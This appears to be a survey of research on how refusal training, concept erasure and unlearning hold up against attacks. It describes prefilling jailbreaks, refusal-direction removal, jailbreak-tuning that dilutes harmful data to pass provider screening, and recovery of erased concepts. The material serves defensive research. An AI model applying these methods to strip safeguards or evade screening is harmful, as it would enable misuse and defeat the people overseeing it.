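Kwon counted refusals by matching stock phrases, which can badly overstate an attack's success. But a closer reading of 50 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B supports the result here, because 45 of the 48 that weren't refusals contained coherent harmful material.

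A probe still classified the requests as harmful. Its average score was 0.975 for harmful requests the model went on to answer, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones. The attack could not have changed these scores, because the probe reads the activations at the end of the request, which depend only on earlier tokens. The high scores show that the model complied even though its activations clearly marked the requests as harmful.

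Input classifiers also have an advantage against prefilling because they read the request before the prefilled response text. However, attacks that reword or encode the request change what a classifier or probe reads.

Kwon then tried to bring refusal back by adding the "harm" direction to the activations during the answer. The experiment covered only the planted opening and the next 18 tokens, and varied where the signal went:

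| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

The decision therefore stays open to change for only several tokens. Part of this effect comes from any disturbance to the model, since in a related run a random direction restored refusal on 14% of requests, compared with 48% for the harm direction. Kwon got a larger effect by adding the full difference between the model's activations while refusing and while complying. This raised refusals to 74%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

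The planted opening might switch off a safety mechanism, or it might make the model continue what it has begun, as any text does. To test these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the early answer tokens to the opening. Attention is the part of a language model that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the chat model, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Kwon then repeated the test on the base model, which has no safety mechanism to switch off because it has had no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens left it at 64%. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result.

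The opening thus seems to work mainly through ordinary text prediction. Safety training had added a weaker tendency to refuse, which appeared once the opening's influence declined.

These experiments leave some doubt about larger systems. Kwon ran the full set on only two models, both under 4 billion parameters, and refusals did not clearly return in the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The probe also depends on AdvBench's phrasing. It gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97 but harmful requests from XSTest only 0.49. Adding a second source of training data raised its false alarm rate on XSTest's safe prompts from 12% to 64%. Providers can block this attack by not letting customers write the start of the answer, and OpenAI's interface did not allow it when Yeo and colleagues ran their tests. This defense doesn't work when people run open-weight models on their own computers.

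### Training that tries to go deeper

More examples of ordinary refusals don't seem to help. Yeo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training of this kind, and an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request then succeeded on 98% of targets, up from 88%. Several methods instead train the model to refuse under conditions that resemble an attack:

- Recovery examples start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the model practises changing course.
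- Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the activations that would make the model comply, then trains it to refuse despite them.
- DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, and trains the model to refuse without it.
- Circuit breakers push the model's activations towards nonsense when it starts to produce harmful content.

Fail-closed alignment, which Coalson and Hong introduced in February 2026, aims to build the missing backup. Each round has three steps:

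1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it, together with every direction found in earlier rounds, from the activations: h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions.
3. With the directions missing, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. On 4,700 harmless requests, with nothing removed, train it to stay close to the original model's answers.

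After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. For a version that removed only the newest direction in each round, attack success reached 97% under the same test, so its directions had not become independent.

Coalson and Hong compared the methods on five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak. The false refusal rates below are simple averages over the five models.

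| Training | Attack success | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 28.4% | 7.6% | 1.6% |
| Recovery examples | 11.1% | 41.2% | 3.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 38.8% | 6.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 40.4% | 5.8% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 20.4% | 2.5% |

Every method increased false refusals. Fail-closed alignment increased them least, which is its clearest advantage, because its lower attack success rate compared with latent adversarial training could be due to chance. Even this advantage deserves less weight, because the XSTest figures come from 50 prompts per model, and Coalson and Hong had trained their own models on the other 200.

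Training on recovery examples cut attack success to 9% or less on four of the models, but it barely helped on Gemma-2-9B, where attacks still succeeded 39.6% of the time. An attack that rearranges the words of the request worked 82% of the time on that model. The attack suppressed activity along the model's refusal direction by 96%, and when the researchers restored that direction, it stopped working altogether. The training had apparently left the model dependent on one direction. Fail-closed alignment reduced this attack's success on Gemma-2-9B to 21.5%, which is still high.

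All four trained defences in the table have faced a limited kind of adaptive test. Three of the six attacks searched for prompts against each defended model itself, using gradients, an evolutionary search or a second model that rewrote the request. The attack that used a second model succeeded at most 4% of the time on any model with fail-closed alignment, but at least 17.5% of the time on at least one model with each of the other defences. The other three attacks used fixed templates or a single rewriting. However, these were standard attacks at standard settings, and nobody redesigned them around the defence. Nasr and colleagues did design attacks around circuit breakers and reached 100% success, which is a reason to treat the low figures in the table as provisional.

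More persistent attackers succeed more often. With up to 7,200 random variations of each request, the attack success rate against fail-closed alignment was 14% on Llama-2-7B and 12% on Gemma-2-2B. The rates were 20% and 10% for latent adversarial training, 58% and 12% for recovery examples, and 98% and 82% without a defence.

Prefilling also remains a problem. Fail-closed alignment reduced the average success rate of prefilling attacks from 49.6% to 21.7%, but they still worked more than 80% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Independent refusal directions evidently don't ensure that a model can recover when its response starts by agreeing to the request.

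Yeo and colleagues trained models to state what a request is for before answering it. The training data included only 100 disguised harmful requests and several times as many harmless ones, each with a written account of what the user actually wanted. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 41% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 56% to 3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Part of this improvement comes from a marker that the system adds after every request, which prompts the model to write the intent first.

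The method also cut the rewriting attack's success rate to 19% on Llama, from 99% to 22% on Qwen, and from 98% to 40% on GPT-4.1-mini. A separate attack with up to 200 rounds of optimisation still succeeded on 49% of targets on Qwen. Yeo and colleagues report fewer false refusals than with the other defences they tried.

### Refusal rates in current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for five models tested without the classifiers that normally surround them. Testers sent clearly harmful requests, and harmless ones on sensitive subjects, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. They tested each model through the API with no system prompt and, where possible, with the instructions it receives in the Claude app. Anthropic counts a response to a harmful request as harmless if it does not help with the harm.

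| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, Claude app | False refusals, no system prompt | False refusals, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

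For Fable 5.1, the app's instructions cut harmful responses from about 5.3% to 0.5%, but added about one false refusal per 300 sensitive but harmless requests. A company that builds directly on the model gets this reduction only if it writes similar instructions itself.

Without those instructions, Fable 5.1 had the lowest share of harmless responses of the five. Most of its shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details as harm reduction. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of these responses discouraged drug use. They still show the risk of answering partially, since the model has to judge in every sentence what is safe to include.

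In long conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to adopt an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. A trained model can consider such context but usually can't verify it.

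Anthropic's single-message figures describe plain requests. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber misuse tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for the improvement. OpenAI's broader fixed test uses prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so comparisons with Astra put those earlier models at a disadvantage. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had learned more than the attacks it was trained on.

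OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers over several turns, and these too were absent from its training. The defence counted as successful only if the model avoided unsafe help in all n attempts, and Astra did better than its predecessors on this measure. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own refusals had stopped only 14% of Anthropic's synthetic jailbreaks, but the tests differ too much to measure progress between the two models. Even a 91.5% refusal rate means that about one request in 12 got past the model's own refusals. All these figures are for models whose weights are as the developer left them, and fine-tuning can undo trained refusal.

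## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Unlike trained refusal, concept removal targets the model's ability to produce the content, so the edited model responds to a request for that content instead of refusing it. An edited image generator asked for a nude produces a clothed figure, some other subject or a blur. Developers therefore measure success by how often the concept still appears, and side effects by how the model's other outputs change.

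Developers can filter a concept out of the training data or edit it out of a finished model. Filtering means training a new model, and Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, note that this is very expensive and can weaken the model in general. Editing is far quicker. Their method, S-GRACE, takes about four minutes to remove one concept from an image generator. But an edit has to block every way of reaching something the model has already learned, whereas a model trained on well-filtered data never learned it.

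### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Most research on removal uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image generator from 2022. It works on latents, which are compressed versions of pictures. During training, software adds random noise ε to a latent, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent z_t and the prompt c:

- Loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c)‖².

Here ε_θ is the network's noise prediction and θ are its weights. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. The other layers work only on the picture. The network can also predict noise with an empty prompt, written ε_θ(z_t). The difference between the predictions with and without the prompt shows how the prompt changes the picture.

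Erased stable diffusion (ESD), published in 2023, reverses that pull. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, θ₀, and trains a second copy, θ, on the prompt e for the unwanted concept. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the training target as:

- Target = ε_θ₀(z_t) − η × (ε_θ₀(z_t, e) − ε_θ₀(z_t))
- Loss = average of ‖ε_θ(z_t, e) − Target‖².

The constant η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original model predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With η at 1, the target is −0.1, so the new model learns to lower the no-prompt prediction by 0.3, the same amount by which the prompt raised it in the original model. This training acts only when the prompt is present. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the denoising network more widely.

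Unified concept editing (UCE) needs no training at all. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the text vectors by matrices, and UCE replaces each original matrix W₀ with the matrix W that minimises

- the sum over removed concepts of ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖², plus the sum over kept concepts of ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖².

The vector cᵢ* belongs to a harmless replacement, such as "art" for "Van Gogh". Because the expression is quadratic in W, a single formula gives the minimum:

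- W = W₀ (Σ cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

After the edit, the denoising network receives roughly the signal for "art" whenever someone types "Van Gogh".

Both methods work on words that the developer chose, and other words may still lead to the same picture. Adversarially trained methods, such as AdvUnlearn, Receler and STEREO, look for those other routes during the removal. They alternate between two stages:

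1. With the model fixed, search for an input vector that still makes it produce the concept.
2. With that vector fixed, train the model to stop responding to it.

The search takes most of the computing time. Yin and colleagues compared searches that used 100, 10 and 1 random noise samples in total. The resulting pictures matched the concept less well as the number of samples fell, with average CLIP scores (a measure of how well a picture fits a text) of 26.2, 25.0 and 23.8. A search with fewer samples therefore trains the model against weaker attacks. S-GRACE adds a term that keeps the vector's meaning close to the concept, which raises the single-sample score to 24.7.

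### Scrambling a subject in a language model

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), published in 2024, applies removal to language models. The developer collects texts on a dangerous subject and a second set of ordinary texts, picks a layer in the middle of the model, and trains a few layers on a loss with two parts:

- Forget loss = average over tokens of ‖h_θ − c·u‖², on the dangerous texts
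- Retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h_θ − h_θ₀‖², on the ordinary texts
- Loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The activations at the chosen layer are h_θ in the edited model and h_θ₀ in the original. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. When the text concerns, say, dangerous biology, the forget loss pushes the activations towards a meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little usable information and the answer comes out wrong or incoherent. The retain loss keeps the activations on other subjects close to their original values. The combined loss scrambles the signal passing through the model without directly deleting any facts, and the information may survive elsewhere in the weights.

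Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, applied this idea to image generation. They began by pushing the output of the text encoder's first block towards random vectors. On a set of 931 prompts that tend to produce nudity, the share of nude pictures fell from 24.8% to 0.75%. The CLIP score for ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187, which means the model had largely stopped following prompts. The first block handles basic features that many words share, so scrambling them damaged many concepts besides nudity.

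The final method, HiRM, still changes only the first block but measures the loss at the last one, where the encoder has assembled the meaning of the whole prompt. With random targets, 2.5% of the pictures generated from the same prompts still contained nudity, and the CLIP score was 0.301. A second version, HiRM-S, replaces the random targets with a related harmless meaning, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

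### Getting the concept back without retraining

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used three methods to remove ten everyday objects, such as aeroplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion, then tried to get them back through three kinds of input. The first was text, either plain or adversarially optimised. The second was a learned embedding, a new "word" computed from sample pictures of the object. The third was an inverted latent, which is noise that would lead to an existing picture, found by running the denoising process backwards from that picture. An object detector checked whether the object had reappeared.

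| Input | No removal | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 96.1% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 95.0% | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | – | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | – | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | – | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from the edited model, empty prompt | – | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

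Even with plain prompts, cars still appeared in 59% of pictures after removal with ESD and 51% after removal with Receler, perhaps because cars look so varied. Receler's adversarial training resisted adversarial prompts and also resisted embeddings learned on the original model. It failed against more than half of the embeddings that an attacker could fit to the edited model, and against nearly all the latents from the edited model.

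Customers of a hosted image service can usually send only text and perhaps a picture to edit, so the first two rows describe them best. If the service inverts uploaded pictures, the latent rows do too. The embedding rows matter mainly where people can supply their own embeddings or run the model themselves.

Weng and colleagues also built a repair that, during generation, finds the part of the latent linked to the removed concept and overwrites it with fresh noise. With the repair, recovery from the edited model's latents fell to between 35% and 54%. But the repair runs alongside the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

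Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested more methods in an earlier paper, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They removed ten objects and three painting styles and measured how often a classifier still recognised them. In one test, diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finishes the picture. In another, noise-based probing, the researchers add extra random noise at each step to move generation further from its usual path, then keep the picture closest to the concept. Lee and colleagues later ran HiRM-S through both tests and compared its results with the published figures.

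| Method | Learned embedding | Diffusion completion | Added noise | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
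| HiRM-S | – | 9.4% | 7.0% | 81.1% |

RECE repeats UCE's edit on vectors that still bring the concept back. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to get better at this, then subtracts the change from the model's weights. All seven methods that Lu and colleagues tested looked successful with plain prompts, with the concept recognisable in at most 4.4% of pictures. The unedited model scored 78.0% on the completion test.

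HiRM-S cut recovery under diffusion completion to 9.4%, well below UCE and ESD. The published figures for the ESD variants are 32.5% and 37.8%, although Lee and colleagues give them as 21 to 37% in their text. Three other methods did better on this test. Recovery also depends on the number of steps. STEREO's figure rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran ten steps instead of five. HiRM-S has a result only for five steps.

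HiRM-S's result also calls for caution because the method changes only the text encoder, not the network that generates the image. It probably does well at completion because the changed encoder gives the prompt a different meaning, which steers the remaining 45 steps toward a different image. Anyone who has the weights can put the original text encoder back.

Editing the encoder combines well with other methods. On Flux, a newer generator, adversarial prompts for nudity succeeded 41% of the time after ESD alone and 13% after ESD and HiRM together, with almost no change in the CLIP score. After HiRM alone, the same prompts succeeded 38% of the time, possibly because Flux also processes the prompt with a second encoder that HiRM doesn't edit.

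### Damage to permitted content

Removing a concept can damage the model's ability to draw other, permitted concepts. This damage is the counterpart of false refusals, but operators can't undo it by adjusting a threshold while the service is running. It also doesn't appear in logs, because the user receives a poor picture instead of a refusal.

The last column of the table measures this as how often each edited model produced a recognisable result when asked for the other twelve concepts. HiRM-S reached 81.1%, while STEREO and gradient ascent, two of the most robust methods, reached about 52%. HiRM-S's figure is slightly above the 78.0% that the unedited model scored on the thirteen concepts, so some of its lead over UCE may come from differences between the two laboratories' set-ups. Its lead over STEREO and gradient ascent is too large for those differences to explain.

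General quality scores can fail to reflect such losses. One such score, FID, measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. In later tests of Van Gogh removal, STEREO's FID rose only from 14.0 to 15.8 on everyday captions, even though a model edited with STEREO could lose a third of its accuracy on specific objects.

A method can also look better or worse depending on the test. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and objects, removing one object with UCE left only 39% accuracy on other objects, compared with 98% for HiRM-S. Yet UCE kept 75% in the tests by Lu and colleagues. UnlearnCanvas uses a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the benchmark's own pictures, and the damage UCE does evidently depends on the model and the concepts.

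Close neighbours suffer most. UCE's formula suggests why. If the vectors for two celebrities are nearly the same, their products with any moderate matrix W are nearly the same too, so an edit that redirects one drags the other along. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, found that existing methods could keep general picture quality while damaging such peers, for instance Will Smith after the removal of Barack Obama. Their remedy limits how far the edit moves the concept:

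- Push loss = max(sim(W e, W₀ e) − m₁, 0)
- Pull loss = max(m₂ − sim(W e, W₀ g) / sim(W₀ e, W₀ g), 0).

Here e is the vector for the name, g is the vector for a general term such as "person", and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The push loss stops once the name has moved far enough from its old meaning. With m₂ at 0.4, the pull loss makes the name keep at least 40% of its original similarity to "person". Training never uses the neighbours. Chatthee and colleagues report that the method balances removal and preservation better than earlier methods do, for celebrities, art styles and brand characters.

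*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing every unwanted concept with the same neutral term ignores how each removal affects other concepts, so it chooses a separate replacement for each one. *GRACE* (2026) reports that intervening earlier in denoising removes the concept more fully but disturbs neighbouring concepts and overall quality more.

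Some of this damage has no technical fix, because people may disagree about what a concept includes. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's. The damage also accumulates when several concepts are removed. When Lee and colleagues merged separate HiRM edits for six painting styles, accuracy on the remaining styles was 65.6%, compared with 92.7% for single removals.

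### Has the knowledge gone, or only the way to it?

Lu and colleagues distinguish between steering a model away from a concept it can still draw and destroying its ability to draw that concept. UCE, ESD and HiRM all seem to steer. UCE changes only the matrices that receive text, HiRM changes only the text encoder, and ESD trains the model only on prompts that name the concept. These edits have little effect on the layers that encode what a church looks like, so something other than the name could still lead the model to draw one.

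Critics say that this is true of almost all removal. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods without using any text. Starting from a picture of the removed concept, they searched for initial noise that would lead the edited model to produce the concept again from an empty prompt. The test often succeeded on models that resisted adversarial prompts. The researchers conclude that current methods often cut the link between text and image but leave the visual knowledge in place.

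Developers of newer methods reply that earlier edits aimed at the wrong target. They have two different targets in mind.

Li and colleagues blame the reliance on one word. When they removed "nudity" with ESD, the model's predictions changed for "nudity" and "naked" but hardly at all for "sexual" or "erotic". Their method, AEGIS, replaces the word in ESD's target with a vector that it repeatedly adjusts towards the centre of the group of related meanings. This change alone cut the success rate of one prompt attack from 76% to 26% for ESD, and from 65% to 6% for AdvUnlearn. The full method kept the success rates of three prompt attacks between 3.5% and 12.1%, with little loss of picture quality.

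That is good evidence that a better target blocks more wordings. It doesn't address the critics' objection, because all three attacks use prompts. A target that suits one purpose can fail at another. Bui and colleagues' method, which picks replacements to protect neighbouring concepts, let through 80% to 90% of the same attacks.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, put the target in the picture instead. The group, which overlaps heavily with the one behind TINA+, pairs each image of the unwanted concept with an edited copy that lacks it: the same scene without Van Gogh's brushwork, or the same person with clothes on. Write z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε for the noisy latent of the original picture z, where α_t and σ_t are the amounts of picture and noise at step t. A noise prediction ε̂ implies the clean picture (z_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t. Setting this equal to the edited copy z′ gives the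 prediction that the model should learn:

- Target = (z_t − α_t z′) / σ_t.

The model learns this target with both the original prompt and an empty one. Another loss keeps its predictions on the edited copies close to the original model's. The table shows how often the text-free test recovered each concept.

| Removed concept | No removal | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76% | 60% | 46% | 0% |
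| Taylor Swift's face | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |
| Nudity | 42.4% | 39.0% | 47.5% | 0% |

STEREO reduced the success rate of almost every prompt and embedding attack in these experiments to between 0% and 4%, but the text-free test recovered slightly more nudity from the STEREO-edited model than from the unedited one.

Two experiments on erasing Van Gogh's style support the critics' diagnosis. When Xiang and colleagues trained VisualErase with only the prompt, the text-free test still recovered the style in 66% of cases, compared with 2% when they used only the empty prompt. They also ran the full training but limited which layers it could change. Recovery was 46% when it could change only the cross-attention matrices that receive text, and 0% when it could change only the self-attention layers, which process the picture. The network handles the word and the picture largely in different parts,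 so editing the parts that handle the word does little to remove the picture.

It is less clear whether VisualErase has destroyed the knowledge, because it trains the model to behave differently with an empty prompt, the same condition the text-free test uses. The results also cover only one style, one face and nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the style test used 50 cases, as the group's prompt tests did, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

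The text-free test has a weakness of its own, since the attacker supplies a picture of the very thing the model is supposed to have forgotten. Xiang and colleagues found that ordinary inversion could produce recognisable pictures even from an untrained network, which knows nothing. This casts doubt on the latent results in *M-ErasureBench*, which rely on ordinary inversion and a detector that may need only a rough outline of an aeroplane. TINA+ guards against the problem by checking the size of the latent along the way. For a genuine diffusion path, the expected value is

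- E‖z_t‖² = ᾱ_t ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) D,

where z₀ is the latent of the clean picture, ᾱ_t is the share of its squared size that remains at step t, and D is the number of values in the latent. In the untrained network the size collapsed far below this level, so TINA+ penalises paths that do the same.

An untrained network is a weak control because a competent model might be able to redraw a Van Gogh without having learned his style. People routinely use inversion to edit photographs that a model has never seen. A more convincing control would be a model trained on ordinary pictures but none by Van Gogh. If the test recovered his style from that model too, its success on edited models would be little evidence that they had kept the style.

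The tests differ in how much information about the concept the attacker supplies. An inverted latent contains most of a picture. Diffusion completion requires the original model, which could have drawn the concept anyway, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as an attack. A learned embedding contains less than an inverted latent, though it also comes from pictures of the concept. Added noise contains nothing about the concept, so whatever reappears must come from the model. Judged by the noise test, the critics are right about ESD and UCE, where it recovered 22% to 31% of concepts, although keeping the best of several pictures raises those rates. Their case against STEREO is weaker, since noise recovered only 1.1%, and the published results for VisualErase and AEGIS don't include this test.

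None of the attacks on VisualErase changes the model's weights. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that most removal methods were developed with little attention to whether a concept stays removed after later fine-tuning, which is the easiest thing for the owner of a downloaded model to try.

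## What survives fine-tuning and the release of weights

Further training affects a refusal decision only if the decision is in the weights or depends on them. How much survives also depends on whether the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service or has a copy of the weights.

### Trained refusal on a fine-tuning service

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo a chat model's safety training. Several providers now screen the examples customers upload, and the 2023 attacks no longer worked when Murphy, Bowen and colleagues tried them on commercial services for *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025).

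Murphy and colleagues' own attack, jailbreak-tuning, did work. It adds a jailbreak to each harmful training example, so that the model learns to comply whenever that jailbreak appears. They tested it on five OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, three Google Gemini models, and Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. They got past the screening by mixing a few harmful examples into mostly harmless data. A fine-tuning job on these services cost about $50 on average and took up to four hours.

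The most severe kind of jailbreak-tuning brought the models to 0.8 or more on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. A smaller experiment on GPT-4, with an especially low share of harmful data, gives refusal rates after three passes through the data:

| What accompanied the harmful examples | Refusals | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| A trigger phrase | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| A cipher | 52.9% | 0.20 |
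| A jailbreak that appeals to helpfulness | 52.1% | 0.36 |
| An instruction about context and tone | 39.2% | 0.46 |

The cipher lowered refusals about as much as the appeal to helpfulness did, but the answers were less useful, probably because GPT-4 wrote poorly in cipher. Most jailbreak-tuned models otherwise kept their abilities. Of the four OpenAI models tested on general knowledge, only GPT-4.1 mini scored clearly lower, and it did so after every kind of fine-tuning.

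Screening still made the attack harder. Bedrock blocked some of the training runs, and attackers who have to dilute their harmful data to pass screening get a weaker result. Gemini 1.5 Flash had no screening that forced dilution, and undiluted harmful data raised its harmfulness score by around 50 percentage points more than the diluted mixture did. The difference was only 10 to 20 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the diluted mixture had already damaged badly.

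A provider could also test the fine-tuned model before handing it over, but plain harmful requests would be a poor test. When Murphy and colleagues sent such requests to a jailbreak-tuned GPT-4 without the jailbreak, the tuning had little effect. Inspecting the training examples one by one can also miss harm. Murphy and colleagues cite Davies and colleagues (2025), who spread the harm across a dataset so that every example looked harmless.

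Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to releasing an "evil twin" with no safeguards. That conclusion was fair for the model's own refusals in mid-2025, though providers may have improved their screening since. It is too strong for a hosted service as a whole, because the provider can still check every request and response with separate classifiers.

### Refusals lost by accident

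A developer can weaken refusals unintentionally by fine-tuning a model on harmless data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier findings that such fine-tuning sharply raises attack success, and that the effect sometimes peaks after 100 examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems substantially reduced their safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

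Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct led to an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious attacks. The 0.35 probably overstates the harm an ordinary developer would see, because the researchers searched 40 combinations of training settings for the most harmful result that preserved the model's abilities. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments on two small open-weight models, harmless data alone had a limited effect at every setting.

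*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that training on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that turns a recognised danger into a refusal, which would also explain why refusals can be recovered. This fits Kwon's finding that a model can internally mark a request as harmful and still comply. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service or mathematics should therefore repeat its refusal tests on the new version, since the original model's scores no longer apply.

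### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a model refusing even when an attacker has its weights. One of the best-known methods, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and trains the model to withstand them. Papers introducing such methods often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Outside testers have found that the best methods resist only several hundred steps, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

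Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For every model, at least one attack raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74 while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models. Size gave no protection either, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

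TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the defended model answered about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. The defended model lost some of that accuracy by ignoring the requested answer format and the rest by giving wrong answers. Seven defences that the researchers rebuilt, including TAR, also failed against the full set of attacks.

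Such training may be more useful on a hosted service, where the provider can limit the data and length of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for this attack, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Booster failed on every model against the full-strength attack.

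Attackers who have the weights don't need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and a similar method, SEAM, by removing the refusal direction from the model or by writing the start of its answer. These attacks raised the attack success rate from less than 10% to between 16% and 97%. The paper's own defence reduced the rate, but not to the level without these attacks. The paper's explanation is that the harmful knowledge is still in the model, so any method that only restricts access to it leaves other ways to reach it.

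### Relearning a subject after removal

Removal methods such as RMU aim at the knowledge itself, but further training often brings it back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity:

- Recovery = accuracy after relearning − accuracy after removal.

After a modest amount of training, models treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and those treated with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Models treated with some other methods regained little, but only because those methods had already badly damaged their general behaviour, so low recovery is a good sign only if the model still works.

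Recovery is most revealing when the new training data doesn't contain the missing facts, because a model that regains them from unrelated text must have kept them in some form. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares an edited model with one retrained without the unwanted data. Harmless fine-tuning ideally wouldn't restore the content in the retrained model, but it tends to in the edited one. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models edited to forget dangerous biology regained some of it after fine-tuning on general text.

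*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to which directions the edit changes in the model's activations. Activations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along many minor ones. Removal mostly changes the dominant directions, and relearning easily reverses those changes. The paper's method relies on changes to the minor directions, which relearning reverses much less, and it proved more robust.

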